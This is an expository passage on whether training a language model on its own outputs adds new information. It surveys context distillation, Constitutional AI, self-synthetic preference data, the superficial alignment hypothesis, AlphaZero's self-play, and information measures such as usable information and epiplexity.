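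Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would instead have trained the model to predict those conversations. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list does not predict that a new text will begin with 64. It does recognize the pattern quickly once a text starts counting.

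Their solution, context distillation, trains the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the starting model and p_θ is the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is the average of log(p₀(X | C) / p_θ(X | C)) over texts drawn from p₀(X | C). It is zero only when p₀(X | C) and p_θ(X | C) are the same distribution.

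In the quiz example, suppose the prompt raises the weight of the answering task from 0.2 to 0.95 and changes nothing else. If the text always makes clear which task the model is performing, the divergence starts at

0.95 × log₂(0.95 / 0.2) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.8) ≈ 1.9 bits

Training closes the gap between the model with and without the prompt by raising the weight without the prompt to 0.95. If a model generates samples and trains on all of them under the same conditions, they don't push it in any direction on average. In context distillation, only the teacher has the prompt, so its samples push the student toward the teacher's behavior.

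Askell and colleagues ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, over existing text with the prompt in front. Half was ordinary pretraining text and half came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. At each token they stored the model's 50 highest probabilities, and then trained models of every size to match them. So only the 52-billion-parameter model learned from itself, while the smaller ones learned from a stronger model. The prompt and the text came from outside the model, and the model supplied the probabilities.

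On many of the tests, context distillation worked about as well as the prompt. Human raters slightly preferred the prompted 52-billion-parameter model, choosing the distilled one in 46% of comparisons. The prompt improved the models' scores on questions about avoiding harm, although none of its 14 conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. The prompt seems to have brought out a general kind of assistant, with the model filling in the details from its pretraining.

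The results of tests for toxic language look much like a change in task weights. An automatic detector gave most of the base model's continuations low toxicity scores and a smaller group high scores, with few in between. In the largest model, both the prompt and context distillation moved probability from the high-scoring group to the low-scoring one. However, the gap between the groups may come partly from the detector, since a program trained to sort text into two classes tends to give extreme scores.

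The loss does not require C to consist of examples of good conduct. If C were a document, the same training could store the document's facts in the weights, and the model would then learn something new from its own outputs.

### Written principles as the outside signal

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a similar approach to make a model less harmful. In the supervised stage, they gave a model a request that would probably draw out a harmful answer, then asked it to criticize its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally rewrites its answer to advise against the idea. The training example consists of the original request and the rewritten answer, without the principle or the criticism.

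The model is trained to give the improved answer without the instructions that produced it, which is close to context distillation. Sampled text works as well as stored probabilities here because the average loss on a teacher's samples is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each revision. They used 182,831 harmful requests and collected four successive revisions of the answer to each. People had written 42,496 of these requests, and a pretrained model had written the rest. To keep the model helpful, the researchers added answers to 135,296 ordinary requests that people had written. Crowdworkers found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful than the pretrained model. It was still more harmful than a model trained with human feedback on both qualities, and Bai and colleagues then improved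 it with reinforcement learning.

Some of their checks suggest that the principles mainly elicited behaviour the model could already produce. Using more principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness scores. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful. For large models, asking directly for a revision worked almost as well as asking for a criticism first. If the model had needed the criticism to learn why its answer was harmful, leaving it out should have made the revisions worse by a larger margin.

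Much still came from outside the model. Bai and colleagues supplied the principles, the human-written requests, and examples of criticisms and revisions, because the model sometimes wrote one when it should have written the other. The largest outside contribution was a set of human judgements of helpfulness. The model that wrote the answers had already been trained on these judgements through reinforcement learning, while the model fine-tuned on its answers had only been pretrained. The paper's abstract describes this as fine-tuning "the original model", but the second model had none of the first model's extra training. Its new helpfulness therefore came partly from those human judgements, and it may also have picked up other traits of the first model that no principle mentions.

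### When the model also writes the requests and the preferences

Self-Alignment Optimization leaves still more of the work to the model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, begin with a short description of a person, such as a political analyst who specializes in El Salvador. The model writes a request that this person might make, then two responses to it, and then decides which response is better. The researchers used 60,000 such comparisons by default and trained with SimPO, a method that learns from pairs of responses. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

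−log σ( (β / |y_w|) log p(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log p(y_l | x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Dividing by the length means that the method compares average log-probabilities per token. With the values that Yin and colleagues chose, β = 10 and γ = 3, the preferred response has to lead by 0.3 per token before the expression inside σ becomes positive. That corresponds to tokens about 35% more probable on average.

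They applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first two rows of the table give the share of comparisons a model wins in tests of open-ended chat. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length. The other rows give accuracy on questions with known answers.

| Test | Gemma before | Gemma after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 51.1% | 69.2% | 22.9% | 33.3% |
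| Arena-Hard | 40.8% | 54.3% | 20.6% | 28.1% |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 72.3% | 72.0% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 82.3% | 80.3% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Average of six tests, including these two | 74.3% | 74.4% | 68.2% | 68.2% |

Both models became much better at chat, while their average score on the factual and reasoning tests hardly changed. We would expect this if training changed how they answered but added little to what they knew. The one exception was a harder set of math problems, on which Gemma improved from 46.4% to 49.6%.

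Before this training, Gemma already answered questions instead of adding more questions. The mixture account therefore needs finer distinctions to explain Gemma's gains, such as between brief and thorough answers. With fine enough distinctions, however, the account could explain any improvement as a change in the mixture's weights. The flat scores on knowledge tests keep it from being empty here.

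Answer length explains part of the gain. Gemma's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 27.9 points, or by 18.1 points after adjusting for length. In a second round, with a different model as judge, the unadjusted rate rose from 74.1% to 86.5%, but the adjusted rate rose only from 70.3% to 74.1%.

The preferences did matter, since Gemma's win rate, unadjusted for response length, fell from 39% to 9% when Yin and colleagues chose the preferred responses at random. They conclude that Gemma's own judgements were better training data than those of GPT-4-level models. The unadjusted win rates support this, but the length-adjusted rate was slightly higher after training on the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (71.5%) than after training on Gemma's own (70.3%).

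Yin and colleagues call the method fully self-synthetic because the model writes all the requests, responses and preferences. Three things still came from outside:

- The starting models. Google and Meta had already tuned them to follow instructions.
- The descriptions of people. These came from Persona Hub, a collection built automatically from web text. Without them, 45.7% of Gemma's requests were repeats, and variations on a request to summarize *Pride and Prejudice* made up more than 700 of 10,000. With them, repeats fell to 0.7%, and the win rate after training was 72.3% instead of 62.5%.
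- The judging instructions. The researchers told the model to consider relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity. Removing any one of the four cost less than 1.5 points.

None of these supplied the answer to any particular request, and one of the paper's examples suggests that the model still lacked some facts after training. Yin and colleagues asked Gemma to name famous actors who began their careers on Broadway. They present the trained model's answer as more comprehensive, and it does name many more actors. But it also includes the false claim that Emma Stone made her mark on Broadway before she succeeded in film. Her Broadway debut came in 2014, after several hit films. The answer from before training had credited Meryl Streep with a Tony Award that she never won.

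## How much of an aligned model's behaviour was already in the base model?

Yin and colleagues' models became much better at chat, while their knowledge scores hardly changed. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts this pattern for alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named in *LIMA*, is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

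### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment mainly teaches style, a small set of good examples should be enough. They took 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote another 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens, nearly all written by people. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B only on these examples.

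Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading chatbots of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as the other model's in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA 65B model trained on the 52,000 machine-written examples in the Alpaca dataset.

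The best evidence for the hypothesis came from longer conversations. LIMA was trained only on single exchanges, and in ten test conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training data and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are very few to learn dialogue from, so LLaMA must have picked up most of that ability in pretraining.

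The ratings are weaker evidence for the rest of the hypothesis, because they measure which answers people liked, and a claim about knowledge and abilities in general needs tests with right and wrong answers. Even in these ratings, people preferred GPT-4's answer outright in 57% of comparisons.

### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They had a tuned model answer a question by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. They called a token unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

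Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The remaining 8% or so of tokens were shifted, slightly more than the 5% to 7% that Lin and colleagues report for three pairs of models. Many of the shifted tokens set the tone or structure of an answer ("Thank", "However", "Here", "Remember") or belonged to a refusal ("sorry", "cannot"). In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and weight were mostly unshifted. The two models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer and less as it went on.

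This comparison helps the base model a lot, because at every position it continues text that the tuned model wrote. A few tokens can also change the meaning of a whole answer, as when "cannot" replaces "can". Suppose 14 tokens in a 200-token answer are shifted, and the base model gives each of them a probability of 0.05. The probability that it would choose all 14 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. It might write an equally good answer in other words, but we can't tell from the token counts whether it would.

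Lin and colleagues therefore tested whether a prompt alone could get base models to answer well. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three example answers in the style of ChatGPT. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the average grades.

| Base model | Plain prompt | With URIAL | Tuned version |
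|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

No weights changed, so these base models already had nearly everything needed to earn such grades, but the grades again depend heavily on style. Lin and colleagues found the open models weak at code and mathematics, with or without URIAL, and expected these tasks to need further training. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise suggests that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier findings implied.

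### Imitating a stronger model

If fine-tuning conveys mostly style, even training on a much stronger model's answers should improve a model's style more than its knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) in effect tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output.

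LLaMA picked up ChatGPT's style almost completely after being trained to imitate it. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before training and 81% after. For comparison, ChatGPT used a list again in 83% of its own second answers. The share of LLaMA's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

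Accuracy did not follow. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia on which ChatGPT scored 31, the results were as follows:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

As with Self-Instruct's scores, part of both changes may come from the format of the answers, since the benchmark counts only exact matches, which favours answers of a few words. The models' knowledge may therefore have changed even less than their scores.

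Gudibande and colleagues concluded that modest fine-tuning mainly trains a model to extract its own knowledge, and warned that training it on facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. They acknowledged that a far larger and more varied set of answers might transfer more.

### Abilities that keep improving

The critics of the hypothesis turned to tasks with right answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on sets of up to 10,000 examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Performance P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law:

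P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

They also trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K problems with worked solutions. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time. The judge overwhelmingly preferred a model that was usually wrong, which is a serious problem for the evidence from ratings, at least when a language model does the rating.

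Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the models' errors. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. They concluded that models do not learn their abilities entirely in pretraining.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because further examples could just be making an existing ability more reliable. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the general point that elicitation and teaching can start from the same score and can both raise accuracy as the amount of data grows.

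In another experiment, they collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended and wrote questions that required a model to recall an event and then take one more reasoning step. Before seeing the events, the base model answered 12% of these questions, and a version already trained on multi-step questions answered 27%. Fine-tuning on the events raised these scores to 37% and 55%, so the two models gained about equally, 25 points and 28. The earlier training made a clearer difference when the researchers put the event in the prompt instead. The base model then gained 22 points and the trained version 44, so the earlier training had improved the model's use of facts in its prompt.

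In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert also calls the hypothesis wrong. He favours the elicitation theory but objects to calling the result superficial. A base model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can learn to reason at length and then score higher on many other reasoning tests, which is much more than a change of tone. His main argument for elicitation is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems far surpasses supervised training on millions of examples.

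The number of problems is a reasonable guide to how much information training adds from outside the model. Suppose there are 5,000 problems with three-digit answers. However many attempts the model makes, marking them right or wrong cannot provide more information than the answer key contains, which is about 50,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. The wording of the problems adds more, but the total is still tiny compared with the pretraining data.

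### Measuring what someone has to add

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the dispute into a question about length: how long a program does it take to get a given performance out of a model? They define a task T by the inputs x that come up, how often each does, and a rule that scores any output. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

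C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program may also use a model's weights θ, at no cost in length, the definition becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P_θ) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

where P_θ is a program with access to θ, and its length excludes the weights. The difference between the two quantities is the information that the model contains about the task. A program that solves school mathematics from scratch would presumably be very long, but one that can call on a pretrained model might need little more than a prompt. The hypothesis then says that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is high and C(T_δ | θ) is low. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for "low", and report how performance changes with length.

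No general procedure can find the shortest program, so they built many programs and measured those. Each one gives an upper limit on the complexity. The programs are Python scripts, with software libraries free of charge, and they adapt the model in one of three ways:

- Prompts. The script stores a compressed prompt and puts it before each question.
- Training data. The script stores compressed examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
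- Weights. The script stores a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, usually at 16 bits per number.

The model itself compresses the text. A token to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. Examples close to what the model would have written anyway therefore take few bits to store.

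The experiments used three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. On GSM8K, the pretrained models answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of questions correctly. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. The prompting script alone takes up 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, the prompt was only about 650 bits. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. Following instructions that can be checked precisely, such as writing only in lower case, took more bits, with the best results at a little over 1.25 megabytes. By comparison, Olmo3 7B's pretraining data was 23.7 terabytes.

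These results also help to explain the critics' findings. Raising Olmo3 32B's score on GSM8K from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of 151 kilobytes, nearly 280 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%, and even the longest programs did not score much higher. A small amount of information brings most of the performance, but the remaining gains take far more, so performance can keep rising with more examples even when most of the ability was already in the base model.

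Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, no program got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6% but was 5 million bits long, and the best program for SmolLM3 was 50 billion bits long, or about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved performance further. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining made possible.

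However, post-training also raised the best performance. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, and from 49.6% to 70.5% on the instruction test. No program tested on the pretrained model scored as high. A shorter program that does may exist, since the measurements are only upper limits, but the result is consistent with post-training adding new abilities.

Both models' post-training also included training data for these two tests, which complicates the comparison and is why the researchers ran two further tasks. The pretrained checkpoint probably also predates a middle stage of training, in which SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens. That stage may account for some of the apparent effect of post-training.

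### Where fine-tuning changes the network

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest, which has 64 layers, the similarity between the two versions' representations of text stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, on a scale where 1 means identical, then fell to about 0.94 by the last layer. When the researchers did their own fine-tuning, the weights also changed most in the last layers.

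The largest changes seem to be close to the output, as we would expect if fine-tuning altered only style, but at least in mathematics, the most useful changes seem to be in earlier layers. On GSM8K, OLMo2-1B scored 13.5% after training only the last fifth of its layers, against 19% after training all of them. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% after training one block of middle layers, against 28% after training all of its layers.

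The study gives only a rough map of the layers. Its best 32-billion-parameter model scored 32% on GSM8K, below the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the training settings mattered a great deal. Zhao and colleagues also swapped layers between base and tuned models, but in the example they describe, this changed MMLU scores by at most 0.3 percentage points. A layer's position also does not show whether a change in it elicits an old ability or creates a new one.

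### From borrowed data to the model's own

People or other models wrote most of the training data in these studies. People wrote LIMA's examples and GSM8K's solutions, and ChatGPT generated the imitation data. For the instruction-following test, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used answers from a further-trained version of Olmo3 32B and kept only those that passed an automatic check. These answers are close to self-generated data for Olmo3 32B, but training the smaller models on them is distillation from a stronger model.

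The findings about style should also apply to self-generated data. If 150 million tokens from ChatGPT added little general knowledge, a model's own text, produced without documents or other outside help, should add no more. The steady gains in mathematics apply less well, because Raghavendra and colleagues' models learned from correct worked solutions. A model that writes its own solutions will get some wrong, and we can't tell from these experiments whether its accuracy would keep rising.

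Reinforcement learning offers more direct evidence because the model writes its own training text, although an outside check usually supplies the rewards. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared next-token probabilities before and after such training and found that they hardly differed at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and more than 98% with SimpleRL. Training on a model's own text, like training on human-written data, can therefore leave most predictions nearly unchanged, though here too a few tokens can redirect a whole solution.

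For a fully closed loop, the definition of task complexity implies a strict limit. Let θ′ be the weights after a model has trained on its own text, and let L be the length of the code that runs the loop, including the seed for its random numbers. Anyone with the original weights θ can run that code to obtain θ′, and then run the shortest program for θ′. So, apart from a small constant for joining the two programs,

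C(T_δ | θ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ′) + L

The adaptation scripts that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured took between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, not counting stored data, and the code for a simple loop need not be much longer. By this measure, a closed loop can shorten the adaptation program by at most about a kilobyte, however much the model improves. Any outside prompts would add their compressed length to L. The limit is this low because program length, like mutual information, does not depend on computing time.

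## Does the no-new-information argument hold when computing power is limited?

The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. A short program could find these moves by following every line of play to its end, a method called minimax. But chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer that examined 80,000 of them a second would need about 10³⁹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Playing well therefore requires a faster method, and the rules do not provide one.

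AlphaZero learned one by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules and a neural network with random weights, but no human games and no advice on strategy. For each position, the network produces a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats three steps:

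1. Search. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations, which look ahead mainly along moves that the network rates highly or that the search has seldom tried. The share of simulations that begin with each move, written π, is usually a better guide than p.
2. Play. The program picks moves for both sides in proportion to π until the game ends, and the rules give the result z.
3. Training. The weights change so as to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

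The network thus learns to produce in one step a choice that took 800 simulations, so the next search starts from better guesses. As in context distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model, but here the teacher's advantage is the search instead of a prompt.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. After four hours, its rating passed that of Stockfish, a leading chess program. During training, it also discovered on its own the 12 openings that people play most often. In a later 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second during the match, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero did much more computing per position, so these figures do not compare total computing, but its network clearly had to pick out promising lines very well.

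An observer who knows the rules of chess and has unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about the best moves. The mutual information between AlphaZero's weights and the best moves was therefore zero both before and after training. The data processing inequality holds, but it does not distinguish a program that moves at random from one that beats Stockfish.

### Information and stored computation

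In 2022, Branwen judged self-training schemes by asking where the new information came from. Branwen's later essay, *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), adds that a model's outputs can also be valuable because of the computation that went into them. A person who picks the best of 1,024 samples adds at most 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,024 = 10). Transcripts of games that Stockfish played add none, since everything in them follows from the rules. Yet a language model that trains on these transcripts can learn to play fast chess fairly well without searching. On Branwen's account, training stores computation in the weights, so the search happens once and the model uses the results in every later game.

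The essay applies the same idea to language models that train on their own text. When a model solves a problem after a long time trying different approaches, a later model can train on the transcript and reach the answer sooner. Training on the best of many samples is another example.

Computation and information are easier to separate in Branwen's chess example than in most real cases. A developer who trains a model on its successful transcripts has to know which ones succeeded, and that knowledge may come from an answer key. A developer who adds mirrored copies of images to the training data also supplies a fact about the world, that mirroring doesn't change what they show. This is true of a cat but not of the letter "b", which becomes a "d". Branwen, however, classes mirrored photographs as pure computation, reasoning that they only teach a model what an ideal learner would have worked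 out from the originals.

Stored computation can also be useful for only a very narrow range of tasks. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi (Japanese chess) cannot play Go well, even though the same algorithm produced strong networks for both games.

### Usable information

Measuring what a search adds requires a kind of information that depends on the observer's abilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed one. They allow the observer only a certain set V of predictors, such as all linear models. The observer's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average loss that any of these predictors can reach:

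H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X), over all predictors f in V

Usable information is how much this uncertainty falls when the observer sees X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose X is a pair of fair coin tosses, and Y is whether the two tosses differ. In Shannon's theory, X carries one bit of information about Y. But a predictor that can only weight each toss and add up the results does no better than guessing, so X carries no usable information for that predictor. If someone works out whether the tosses differ and adds the answer to X, the usable information rises to one bit. If every possible predictor is allowed, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, and adding the answer doesn't increase it.

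Such increases don't violate the data processing inequality, which concerns Shannon information, although Xu and colleagues describe them as violations. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more accurately that the added feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

Encryption shows how large the difference can be. An observer with unlimited computing power can learn as much about the enemy's plans from an intercepted message as from the original text, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from it. However, if the set V includes a network that happens to contain the key, usable information would be high even if no feasible amount of training could find that network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* raises this objection to the measure, which limits the computation needed to use a predictor but not the computation needed to find it. The measure also leaves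 out how much the observer had to learn to predict well.

### Separating structure from randomness

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", measures how much there is to learn from a dataset. It builds on an old way of describing data in two parts. The first part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The second is the dataset itself, encoded using those probabilities, so that a dataset x with probability P(x) takes log₂ 1/P(x) bits. A longer program makes the total description shorter if it removes more bits from the second part than it adds to the first.

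*From Entropy to Epiplexity* adds a time limit. Let X be the random dataset and |P| the length of program P in bits. Among all programs that can both draw samples and compute probabilities within T steps, P* is the one with the shortest total description:

P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The total then splits into two quantities:

S_T(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the time-bounded entropy

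A very short program can describe a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but encoding a million tosses of it takes about 469,000 more bits, so the tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A million alternating zeros and ones have very little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains patterns that take a long program to capture, and if capturing them saves more bits in encoding the data than the longer program adds.

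No one can search through all programs, so the researchers used neural networks and estimated how many bits it takes to describe the training run that produces the weights. Their simpler estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. This area is small if the loss never falls, or falls at once and stays flat, and large if the loss keeps falling for a long time. For a more rigorous estimate, they trained a student network on a teacher's samples and added up the divergences between the two. The simpler estimate was usually several times higher, but the two methods generally agreed on which datasets had more epiplexity. The time limit covers both training and use, which together take about 6ND + 2NM arithmetic operations for a network with N parameters, D training tokens and M tokens of data to describe.

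### What computation can create

The clearest theorem in the paper concerns pseudorandom generators, the fast programs that computers use in place of coin tosses. Such a generator turns a seed of k random bits into a longer string of n bits. It is secure if no fast test can tell its strings from truly random ones, except with a tiny advantage ε. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For fast observers, the generator's output G has

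n − 2 − nε < H(G) ≤ n + c

S(G) ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. Take a seed of 256 bits, an output of a million bits and a negligible ε. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything. For the fast observer, it is close to a million.

The proof turns any good predictor into a test. To describe the generator's output in far fewer than n bits on average, a fast program P would have to assign many outputs a probability much higher than 2⁻ⁿ, which is each string's probability under pure chance. Probabilities sum to one, so P can assign at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings a probability of at least 2ᵗ times 2⁻ⁿ, and a truly random string is among them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. Checking whether a string is among them is a fast test, and no fast test has an advantage greater than ε, so the generator's output is among them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Adding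 up these bounds for t = 1 to n shows that P can save at most 1 + nε bits on average.

This proves that computation can create apparent randomness, but the same theorem shows that the output contains almost nothing to learn. Developers who train models on synthetic data need output that models can learn a lot from. The paper's result about structure is much weaker. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are datasets whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, but this lower bound only doubles when n goes from a thousand to a million. The researchers think it likely that a short program can create a large amount of structure, but their evidence comes from experiments, and they have not proved it.

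The main experiment used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with values 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits are enough to state a rule, and there are 256 rules. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The networks had one to nine layers, and the researchers estimated the information in 100 million tokens of final rows.

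| Rule | What happens to a cell | Training loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | It takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | Falls quickly, then stays flat | Low | Low |
| 30 | It becomes 1 if either its left neighbour is 1, or it or its right neighbour is 1, but not both | Makes no progress | Almost none | Highest |
| 54 | It flips if at least one neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

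Under rule 15, the row after 48 steps is the first row shifted by 48 places, which a network soon learns. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces gliders, patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. The three programs are almost identical and run for the same number of steps. An observer with unlimited computing power could compute the last row from the first row and the rule in every case, so any difference in difficulty comes from the limits of the networks.

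The researchers conclude from their theory that a transformation used to make synthetic data should not have a short program that quickly undoes it. Mathematicians believe Rule 30 is very hard to reverse, but the networks still learned nothing from its output, so meeting this condition is not enough.

A second experiment with rule 54 shows what kind of structure the networks learned. Some models predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out 16 rows on the way, each four steps after the last. With little computing power, the direct models gave the shorter total description. Their epiplexity at first rose with computing power, probably because they were learning more about gliders and their collisions. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned to apply the rule itself, which takes a much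 shorter program. So the structure the direct models had learned consisted of shortcuts that an observer with more time would not need. The researchers expect this kind of drop to be rare with natural data, where more computing power usually reveals more structure.

AlphaZero fits the same pattern. Its network has tens of millions of parameters, while minimax is a short program that would take impossibly long to run.

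### Structure that may not be useful

The researchers stress that epiplexity does not measure how useful the structure is for any particular task. In their chess experiment, for example, they trained models on records of human games that listed either the moves or the final position first. Both versions contain the same Shannon information, but predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first version had more entropy and epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained on that version were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage in a position, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

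The measure also doesn't depend on whether the text is true. A long, consistent encyclopedia of an invented country could have as much epiplexity as one about France. If a model makes the same kind of error throughout its own text, that pattern also counts as structure.

### What a model can learn from its own samples

A language model is already an efficient program for producing its own samples. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines a version of the measure for an observer who already has a given model, but leaves its use with pretrained language models to later work. Applied to self-training, the definition gives a simple result. Let m be the model, Y a set of its samples at temperature 1, and H(Y) their Shannon entropy. A program that runs m and reads off its probabilities needs some small number of bits, c, and describes the samples in H(Y) bits on average. No program can use fewer than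 H(Y) bits for the samples, so for the best program P*

|P*| + H(Y) ≤ |P*| + E[log₂ 1/P*(Y | m)] ≤ c + H(Y)

and therefore |P*| ≤ c. As long as there is time to run m, its ordinary samples contain almost no structure for an observer who has m. This matches the earlier result that unfiltered samples give training no direction on average. A different model could still find plenty to learn in them, which is why ordinary distillation works. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, makes a similar point about simulators. A simulated crisis can teach a risk model a great deal, but if the learner already has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the results can collapse.

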